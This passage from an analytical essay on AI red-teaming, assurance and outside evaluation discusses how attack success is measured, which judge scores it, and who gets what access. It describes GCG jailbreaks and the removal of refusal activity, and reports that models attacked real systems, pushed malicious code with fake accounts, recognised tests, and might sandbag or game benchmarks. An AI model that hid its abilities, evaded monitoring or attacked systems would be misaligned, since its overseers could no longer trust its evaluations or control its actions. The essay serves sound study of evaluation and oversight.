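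The content of the list is also open to dispute. The standard's 2024 predecessor was National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated it, observed that regulators everywhere would recognise some of the risks, such as algorithmic bias, while others are specific to China's tightly censored internet. A government can use the same sampling and pass marks to protect users or to control what they read. CSET also thinks it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 version, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and often replace their models.

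### Why companies leave findings unfixed

Ren and colleagues studied testing inside such companies by interviewing 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. The interviewees worked at technology companies, outside testing firms and universities, and on government projects. Their average age was 26, more than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women. The interviews took place before the current standard came into force.

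Timing was the most common obstacle. Eleven of the interviewees described red-teaming that began only after the software was built, and four described tests just before release. Fixing a serious flaw at that stage is expensive and delays the launch, so managers have a reason to hope the testers find nothing. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders (the blue team) win because this would save a lot of trouble later.

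Another interviewee had tested weather-prediction software. His team produced fake reports of weather disasters with some entertaining details, and the company's leaders at first thought they might make good social media promotion. The team also got into the system's back end and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not fix it.

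Red teams were also smaller and more junior than the teams whose work they criticised. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Testers who worked closely with the developers had a different problem, because they knew how the developers had trained the model and tended to look for faults along the same lines.

External rules narrowed red-teaming further. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Such testing can find only the harms already on the list. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company did not want to be the least compliant on safety but would "aim to be the second least", because regulators were unlikely to single out one offender among many.

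Most of the testers' companies offered no formal psychological support to people who looked at violent or pornographic output all day. At the e-commerce company, managers gradually moved the work on AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they thought less likely to quit.

The study drew on seventeen people, some of whom recruited one another, so it cannot show how often companies bury a finding. Most of the managers they complained about also had no chance to reply. The study is better evidence of how findings get buried, and the pressures it describes, such as launch dates and the cost of late changes, also exist outside China. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development and studying the people who will use the product.

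In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) propose that a red team work on a product from conception to retirement. The team would first ask whether the problem needs AI at all. A company can then abandon a bad idea before spending much on it, though it will still have to test whatever it eventually builds.

### Letting the public test

If a company's own testers are too few and too close to the product, one remedy is to invite the public to test it. In August 2023, about 2,200 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, looked for flaws in eight language models. Majumdar and colleagues call it the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Singapore's government organised another exercise in late 2024, in which participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in English and in their own languages. The range of languages matters because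 most testing is still in English, according to Majumdar and colleagues. They add that red-teamers employed by AI companies often know little about the history, law or culture of the places where people will use a product.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, makes the fullest argument about public red-teaming events. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events, and found that most red-teaming of generative AI follows the same procedure. An organiser gathers critical thinkers, gives them access to a system, asks them to provoke bad behaviour, and uses the results to correct the system and test later ones.

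Singh and colleagues object that public red-teaming events involve people too late. Participants can report what is wrong with a finished product, but they have no say in what the company builds or in what counts as a harm. The paper asks whether the public is being protected or merely used at these events. Red teams in the armed forces and in computer security examine routines and organisations as well as equipment, because accidents often result from a combination of all three. Singh and colleagues want AI red teams to do the same, and to start with the harms people meet in everyday life, early enough for developers to prevent them. They still value the events as public education, since participants learn how the models fail.

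Critics usually reply that crowds find common failures but rarely the ones that require an expert. Someone from Jakarta may notice at once that a chatbot's joke about an Indonesian ethnic group is an insult, but very few people at a public event could tell whether its instructions for growing a pathogen would work. Ofcom's warning about inexperienced reviewers partly supports this objection, although it was not about crowds in particular. The number of participants can also be misleading, because a few people may do most of the work, as they did in Anthropic's 2022 exercise with crowdworkers.

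The reply is a good reason not to rely on crowds to test a frontier model, but a much weaker one for a shopping assistant or a homework helper, where common failures do most of the harm. Organisers can also help newcomers by giving them prompt templates, which improved the performance of untrained people in research cited by Ren and colleagues.

Neither point resolves the complaint about who sets the agenda. One of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study recruited users into its red team, but only to stand in for attackers. It chose especially aggressive users and told them to be disruptive. Older people would have had different problems to report. According to the company's own survey, they lose trust in such a product after a single false weather warning.

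### Assurance for a housing tool

Many AI systems in public services do not converse with anyone. When an agency uses software to help allocate housing, a family ranked low on the list never types a prompt. Such a system can fail without being attacked, so a red team that only tried attacks would probably miss the most important faults, such as out-of-date records or a caseworker who accepts every recommendation.

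Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a broader check called assurance, a term borrowed from accounting. In their usage, an audit examines a system's results, usually after deployment, and concentrates on what is wrong. Assurance also examines how the system was designed, built and deployed. It can begin during development and should end with advice on how to improve the system.

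The assessors, who come from outside the team responsible for the system, work with four documents:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life;
- a set of interview questions for everyone involved, from the organisation's leaders to the people affected;
- a scoring guide that describes good and poor practice at each stage;
- a template for the final report, with recommendations.

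Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing resources. They also asked experienced practitioners to assess it. They report that it worked in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. This evidence is early because the researchers tested their own method on only two systems, and they say larger and longer studies are needed. Still, they tested it more than is usual for responsible AI tools. An earlier review they cite found that about two-thirds of such tools came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

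### What Europe will require, and when

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, they include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, which Annex III of the Act lists. AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, can also count. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act require the provider to:

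- manage risks throughout the system's life, and test it before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance;
- check that the data used for training and testing are suitable, and look for bias in them;
- keep technical documentation, and build the system so that it logs its own operation;
- give deployers clear instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it;
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to mislead the system.

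These duties suit hiring and housing tools better than a red-teaming requirement alone would, because they also cover the data and the human overseers. But the articles do not require adversarial testing, and the Act has no equivalent of China's 90 per cent threshold. Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail, but they are late.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council said they were postponing the duties because the standards were delayed and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will supervise the rules and check compliance. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products will apply from August 2028. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, advises companies to use the time to put the required testing and monitoring in place.

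The postponement spares companies from guessing what an adequate test is. It also extends by 16 months the period in which a company can sell software in the EU that ranks job applicants without a duty under these articles to test it first. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

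## What do red-team results prove?

If a red team gets a chatbot to give a working recipe for a poison even once, it has proved that the chatbot can fail in this way. If the team makes 300 attempts and gets nothing, it has learned something about those attempts but much less about the ones it did not think of. CSET, which held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, describes red-team results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions" and warns that people often treat them as a guarantee.

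Searches of past records have the same weakness, since they can be accurate about everything they cover and still give the wrong total. Anthropic's first search of its test runs for break-ins missed one of the four. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the missing transcripts only while assembling material for METR.

### What the numbers show

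Suppose the 300 attempts at the poison recipe are independent and all fail. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. If p were 1 per cent, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. The team can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of failed attempts closely approximates this upper limit, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failures and no successes.

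Even with a limit of 1 per cent, an attacker may well succeed, because attackers can also make many attempts. If the true rate is 1 per cent, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is still 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63 per cent. A red team that stopped after 300 attempts would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no successes at that lower rate.

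Small samples are much more informative when the attack works. If a model breaks into a test network in ten runs out of ten, the lower 95 per cent confidence limit on its true success rate is about 74 per cent, found by solving p<sup>10</sup> = 0.05. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on AISI's Zero Energy network give a limit of about 78 per cent. Those 12 runs are enough to show that the model succeeds more often than not, though only on the network as AISI set it up.

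### Why real attackers break the calculation

These limits hold only if the attempts are independent and resemble the ones attackers will make, and neither is likely. A team's 300 prompts may all be rewordings of the same trick. One good filter would then defeat them all, and the team would have learned little more than it would from a single attempt. Attackers also learn from each failure and share what works. If one jailbreak method in a thousand succeeds against a model, someone who picks methods at random will rarely find one that works, but once anybody finds it and posts it online, anyone who copies it will nearly always succeed.

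Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much the choice of method can matter in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. They tested two attacks on two small, older Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same 520 harmful requests. The first attack, GCG, automatically searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to the request. It succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. The second, which requires access to the model's weights, finds and removes the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing. It succeeded 66 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers scored the answers.

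A developer who had tried only GCG could have run thousands more attempts and calculated a very precise rate of 5 per cent, but that precision would not have helped predict the second attack. The 5 per cent may be too low even for GCG, since the researchers ran it with less computation than its inventors had used. Outsiders can't remove the refusal pattern from a model kept on its developer's servers, so the higher figure matters mainly for models whose weights anyone can download or someone steals.

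Testers can reduce the problem by trying very different methods and giving skilled people time to adapt. CSET suggests always testing a version without safeguards alongside the guarded one, and measuring how far testers had to alter a prompt before it got through. Both steps would make red-teaming exercises easier to compare, but even if testers repeatedly failed to get past the safeguards, that wouldn't guarantee the safeguards will hold.

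A safeguard's test results also apply only where the safeguard is running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, highlights the company's disclosure that its classifiers had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the scale. The filters could not stop attacks in those conversations, regardless of how well they had performed in testing.

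### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Red-teamers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the harmful output they sought. A person or program has to classify each attempt as a success or a failure. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 research papers on red-teaming and found that 66 reported a success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the classification to a scoring model.

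To see how much this matters, the researchers kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the judge. They used eight automatic judges from the papers they had reviewed. The simplest looks for 37 phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. Three are classifiers, and four are prompts that ask the language model GPT-4o for a verdict. The first author also labelled all 1,040 answers from the GCG attack by hand, under written rules. The results for the hand labels and five of the judges were as follows:

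| Judge | GCG, Llama-2 | GCG, Llama-3 | Refusal removed, Llama-2 | Refusal removed, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | not labelled | not labelled |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 66.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 86.5% | 91.3% |

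By every judge's scores, the second attack was far more effective than the first, so a very large difference can show up even with a poor judge. Smaller differences depended on which judge was used. Llama-2 appeared to be the easier model to attack with GCG under the HarmBench classifier, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the harder one under OpenAI's Moderation tool, where the difference was significant. The human labels showed almost no difference between the models.

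Some of this was plain error. OpenAI's tool checks only the answer, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It has no category for misinformation, so it missed many fake news stories. In other cases, the judges differed on what counts as harm. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it as violent, while the HarmBench classifier and the GPT-4o judge in the table treated it as a parody. Under the human labeller's rules, an answer about weapons or hacking counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even steps that would not work, but a fake news story counted only if it could plausibly cause harm.

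The success rate also depends on the threshold for counting an attack as successful. One GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5. For the same models, the success rate was 4.6 per cent when the researchers counted every score of 3 or more, and 1.3 per cent when they counted only 5s, as some papers do. A company could therefore report a lower rate by raising the threshold, without making its model any safer, and a reader could not tell unless the company published the threshold.

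One person supplied the study's labels, all the requests were in English, and the two models are far behind the frontier, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's models. But every tester still has to choose a judge and a threshold, and the choice may be harder for a frontier model, because a more capable model can produce answers that only a specialist could check. Even in this study, the labeller could tell whether code would run but might have accepted an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their definition of harm, the judge's instructions and the threshold, and check the judge against a small sample labelled by people with the relevant knowledge.

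### Abilities that the test did not bring out

When testers report that a model lacks a dangerous ability, they infer this from its failures, some of which may be due to under-elicitation, meaning that the tests did not draw out everything the model can do. A negative finding therefore shows only that the testers' efforts did not elicit the ability, which is one reason the EU's code of practice asks companies to allow a safety margin. Positive findings do not have this problem, because more effort would not make a successful attack disappear.

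By 2026 testers also had the opposite problem, because the best models were solving their hardest tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. It solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement relied partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

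Anthropic had met the same problem a few months earlier, when it argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of the company's autonomy tests could no longer distinguish between strong models, so its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. People who use a model every day may well know more about it than those tests can show, but these people work for the company, and their impressions are not a repeatable test that could be used to compare this model with the next.

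### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it infers that it is being tested. Researchers call this inference "evaluation awareness". It appears in the written reasoning of some models, but in others researchers can detect it only with tools that read internal activity.

Anthropic now measures both whether a model recognises a test and whether that recognition is connected to its choices. For each transcript from an automated audit of behaviour, an investigator with tools for examining the model's internals looks for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A judge then gives a score from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the recognition was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or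 more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

The post, on the online forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for giving these shares without estimating how recognising a test changes what the model does. A model that suspects a test may behave better, as a driver does near a speed camera, and so look safer than it is. But it may also behave worse if it thinks the stakes are imaginary, and an audit may then make it look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. Anthropic's incidents suggest that this can happen, since its models attacked real systems partly because they took them for simulated ones. The figure of 43 per cent is therefore a good reason to trust the audit less, but it does not show whether the audit makes the model look too safe or too dangerous.

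Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined after the incidents, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. To settle this, testers would need to change a model's belief about being tested and hold everything else constant. Anthropic took a step in that direction by rerunning the Mythos 5 incident with stronger and weaker evidence that the systems were real.

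When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this mainly undermines findings about how it tends to behave. Findings about what it can do are less affected, because recognizing a test doesn't enable a model to solve a problem that is beyond its ability.

### Deliberate underperformance

The exception is a model that can solve the problem but deliberately fails, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this if training gave it a reason to avoid looking dangerous, for instance because developers restrict models that score too highly. Its test results would look the same as those of a model that couldn't solve the problem. Better prompts and more computing time, the usual remedies for under-elicitation, may not help if the model is failing on purpose.

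There is much less public evidence here than for test recognition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the first limitation it lists is that these may be stronger than the company believes. The report also treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat, in which a model used for research does slightly worse work across many tasks, none of which would look suspicious alone.

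Testers can try to catch a model that holds back by training it further on the task, which may bring out a concealed ability, or by looking for a sudden drop below the trend set by earlier models. METR's finding that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend is therefore mildly reassuring. However, a model that held back only a little would also pass the trend check, as would one whose predecessors had held back too.

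These problems affect a finding of "no dangerous ability" differently. More effort can usually reduce under-elicitation. Test recognition leaves the finding mostly intact but weakens the separate claim that the model would not misuse an ability it had. Sandbagging, if it happens, could make the finding worthless, and the tests behind the finding are badly suited to detecting it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

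Anthropic's August 2026 report is a good case to study because the company had to combine all this uncertain evidence into one conclusion, and outsiders then checked its reasoning. The 186-page report covers models as they stood on July 15, including Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's staff could use. One section assesses misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that a model with aims its developers did not intend causes a catastrophe. Anthropic rated that risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

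Anthropic's argument for "low" is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known misbehaviour would do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. It bases the last claim on its experience with earlier models, the way it trained these ones, and its tests of their behaviour. It adds that even if all of this proved wrong, monitoring and other safeguards would probably still prevent most kinds of catastrophe.

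METR published its assessment in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at the company's request. METR has since gained much closer access to Anthropic.

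Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. An argument from limited ability is attractive because it holds whatever a model's aims are. But it will eventually stop holding, since each new model is more capable than the last. It also depends on measurements of ability, which METR had struggled to make for Mythos 5.

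The reviewers nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. Examples that the company left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still find the evidence for it inadequate. For example, a reviewer who put the chance of serious hidden misalignment at one in thirty would guess that there was none, but would be right not to rule it out. It is harder to say whether Anthropic could have provided better evidence. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that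 training taught a model to game them. If so, no company could have satisfied METR, and the criticism applies to the whole field.

That defence does not cover what Anthropic chose to withhold. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment. According to The Next Web, the review rated one incident among the most informative about the models' alignment, but the public version omits it. The review argued that the company could have published an abstract account. It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A product's review of its maker is odd evidence, but this one gave the public information that the rest of the report did not.

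METR had reached similar verdicts before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, partly because the models had limited abilities, but warned that the tests could miss misaligned reasoning. METR (2026) added in March that Opus 4.6's ability to recognise tests might have weakened its results, and that Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. Some of METR's confidence that month came from weeks of public use without a major incident. Nobody then knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January. The break-in did not happen in public use, so it does not refute METR's reasoning, but it shows that a lack of known incidents can be weak evidence when nobody has searched the records.

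METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review from November, drew on much more private information. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

Security theater is protection that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) applied the phrase to red-teaming after studying 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They criticized the habit of offering loosely defined red-teaming as an answer to every worry a regulator might have about a model, but they did not argue that the tests were useless.

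All six red-teaming exercises found harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Examples of the findings were published for only three of the exercises, and the full cost for none. Companies often gave so little detail about their fixes that outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. The choice of testers also shaped the results. Crowdworkers and visitors to public events had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to return to subjects where the model failed easily, which left harder ones untested. A company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release because their employer wants to sell the product. Outsiders might recommend it, but they usually have no power to enforce it.

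The best reply comes partly from the same study, where in all six cases red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Fixing such a flaw makes a product safer, even if the company can't tell how many others remain. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's experience, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current practice, but argues that red-teamers should imitate real attacks on whole products, which benchmarks of the model alone can't do. Microsoft is describing its own work, so the paper is better evidence of what a large company can do than of what most companies do.

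Events have also weakened part of the original case. Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that had stopped a release, but in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in attacks on software. Evidence about dangerous abilities can now change a company's plans, even at some commercial cost.

The complaint about disclosure has held up better. AISI's account of Zero Energy included the errors that made its results look stronger than they were, so readers can allow for them. When a company announces only that experts spent months testing its model, "theater" is a fair word for the announcement, even if the testing was excellent. Readers learn nothing about the attacks the experts tried, the judge they used or the flaws they left in place.

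### A test without a rule

An earlier criticism came from a workshop that RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held in September 2023 to advise the British government before the Bletchley Park summit. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants concluded red-teaming "is not a governance mechanism in itself". They thought it useful for assessing known risks but weak at finding unknown or chronic ones. They said that if governments required anything of developers, it should be a complete risk-management system that included red-teaming as one tool.

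The point about chronic risks is hard to dispute. If students slowly lose the habit of writing for themselves because a chatbot does it for them, no single answer is a failure, and a red team could test the chatbot for months without noticing anything wrong. Open-ended testing sometimes finds risks that nobody had listed. Anthropic's staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, for example, but only because someone happened to look.

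Defenders of mandatory red-teaming can answer that regulators need evidence, and companies have reasons not to collect it. A developer that never tests whether its model can help someone make biological weapons has no alarming result to explain. Under a legal duty to test, developers can't avoid such results by not looking for them, even if the law requires nothing else, and inspectors and courts can examine the records if a model later causes harm. Without that duty, a wider risk-management system could consist largely of documents about risks that nobody had measured.

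This reply justifies requiring the tests, but it doesn't answer the workshop's main objection. If a red team reports that a model helps novices make a poison, someone still has to decide how much help is too much, who may stop the release, and what happens if the company disagrees. The American order of 2023 required companies to report results but settled none of those questions.

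## Who should do the testing, and with what access?

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot could help a poisoner can have it tested by its own staff, a security firm, a nonprofit or a government institute, or it can wait for members of the public to try it. Large developers do several of these at once. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI reported that outsiders had tested its o3 model before release, with access to near-final versions and earlier checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). OpenAI's outside testers included the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular.

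### Five kinds of tester

The developer's own team knows the most about the model, and can look up what went wrong in earlier versions and rerun a test the same afternoon. But the team works for the company that wants to sell the model, and can publish only what the company allows. Companies in other industries partly deal with this through internal audit, a team that normally answers to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine how AI developers could do the same, an idea they say has had comparatively little attention. An internal auditor might discover that managers had buried a red team's finding, which an outsider would probably never hear about, but the public would still have to take the company's word for the result.

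Paid contractors bring specialist skills, but they want the company to hire them again, and their contracts determine what they may publish. Experienced contractors can also run flawed tests. Anthropic's models attacked real systems from misconfigured environments that belonged to Irregular, one such contractor.

Independent nonprofits can raise their own money. METR obtained commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which lets it pursue projects that no developer has commissioned. But developers may hesitate to trust a small organisation with their secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Apollo Research tries to reduce the risk of leaks by sharing sensitive information with as few of its people as practical.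 It also excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company.

Government institutes can employ people with clearance to see state secrets. This matters when testers can judge a model's advice on a nerve agent only by comparing it with classified research. Although the institutes don't need a developer's money, they need its cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the two institutes as voluntary. Governments may also have their own reasons to keep a finding secret.

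Unpaid researchers, from academics to hobbyists, have the most freedom to publish but the least access. They normally test the finished product, and the company can close their accounts if their attacks break its terms of use.

### What outsiders can see

The testers who know most about a model are therefore the least free to talk about it. One way to narrow the gap is to show outsiders more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They then define three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

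| Access level | What testers can do | What this helps them check |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query the model and read its answers and written reasoning; try earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version; switch classifiers on and off | Obvious dangerous abilities and jailbreaks; whether a failure is a refusal or a real limit |
| AL2, grey-box | Train the model further on their own data; see the probability of each possible next word; see how classifiers respond | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out; rare behaviour; gaps in the safeguards |
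| AL3, white-box | Read and alter the model's internal activity; train it towards an objective they choose; examine the classifiers directly | Hidden behaviour, including signs of sandbagging |

The company also discloses more at each level. At AL1, it states what its own tests found. At AL2, it describes how it ran them, and at AL3, it hands over the full reports and transcripts so that outsiders can check them for mistakes.

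The probabilities available at AL2 can reveal rare replies in far fewer queries. Suppose a model asked for a poison recipe begins its reply with "Certainly" once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise refuses. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 queries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that reply. A grey-box tester could read the probability of "Certainly" from a single query, but would still need to find out whether the rest of the answer was usable.

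Deeper access makes leaks more damaging. Testers can use the probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a real attack. People who test for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, having testers work on site and using confidentiality agreements. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies to provide. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had used white-box access on a closed model.

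More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for less of another. A thousand pages of test records are of little use to evaluators who have only a week to read them. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week, which was too little time to design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

### The minimum terms in Europe

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets some minimum terms for outside evaluators:

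- For monitoring after release, evaluators get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that companies should provide the same for a full assessment before release, because the risks and costs are similar.
- Evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most tests.
- Companies may not retaliate against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided that the evaluators follow the code's conditions.
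- Companies may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks.

The last two terms protect evaluators who report unfavorable findings, but six weeks is long enough for a company to launch a model before anyone reads the criticism.

The code otherwise provides for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to these standards, but acknowledge that others may interpret the code differently.

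### How much confidence does an audit justify?

Access determines what evaluators can find out, but readers of their report also need to know how much of it depends on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

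A low-level audit of the poison chatbot might establish that the copy the company supplied refused to give recipes. A more thorough audit might check whether the public was using the same copy and whether the filters had been running all year. The filter check would have mattered at Anthropic, whose classifiers had an eleven-month gap that testing the model alone could not have revealed.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more confidential information and make them less reliant on company statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so no company can accurately claim today to have passed an audit capable of ruling out deception.

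The case for audits is that publishing more information would not be enough, because companies rightly keep some details confidential and most readers could not interpret them anyway. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to work like financial auditors, who read confidential accounts and publish a conclusion that investors can use. They also want each conclusion to expire when its assumptions stop being true, since a software update could make a finding out of date within days. Contributors to their paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce. All three organizations could gain work from its proposals, though contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

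The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, gives outsiders a more modest role. Its technical report on third-party assessments treats these assessments as a complement to two stages of internal work, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. Outsiders can confirm the company's findings, add a test with independent methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. The report's summary repeatedly uses the qualifier "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has selected.

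An outsider can also review a company's method without repeating its tests. METR (2025) did this for gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download. METR had advised OpenAI to give clear criteria for its risk thresholds, and its draft review compared two versions of an OpenAI paper to discuss how OpenAI had followed up. OpenAI, which regards unpublished drafts as confidential, asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so without changing its conclusions, but readers lost some evidence of whether OpenAI had acted on the advice.

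### Evaluators inside the company

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the company's staff are using it. Its safety then depends partly on factors such as whether monitoring covers every use, which evaluators can't learn by questioning the model.

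An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluation and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same "employee-like access". The two companies then implemented it quite differently.

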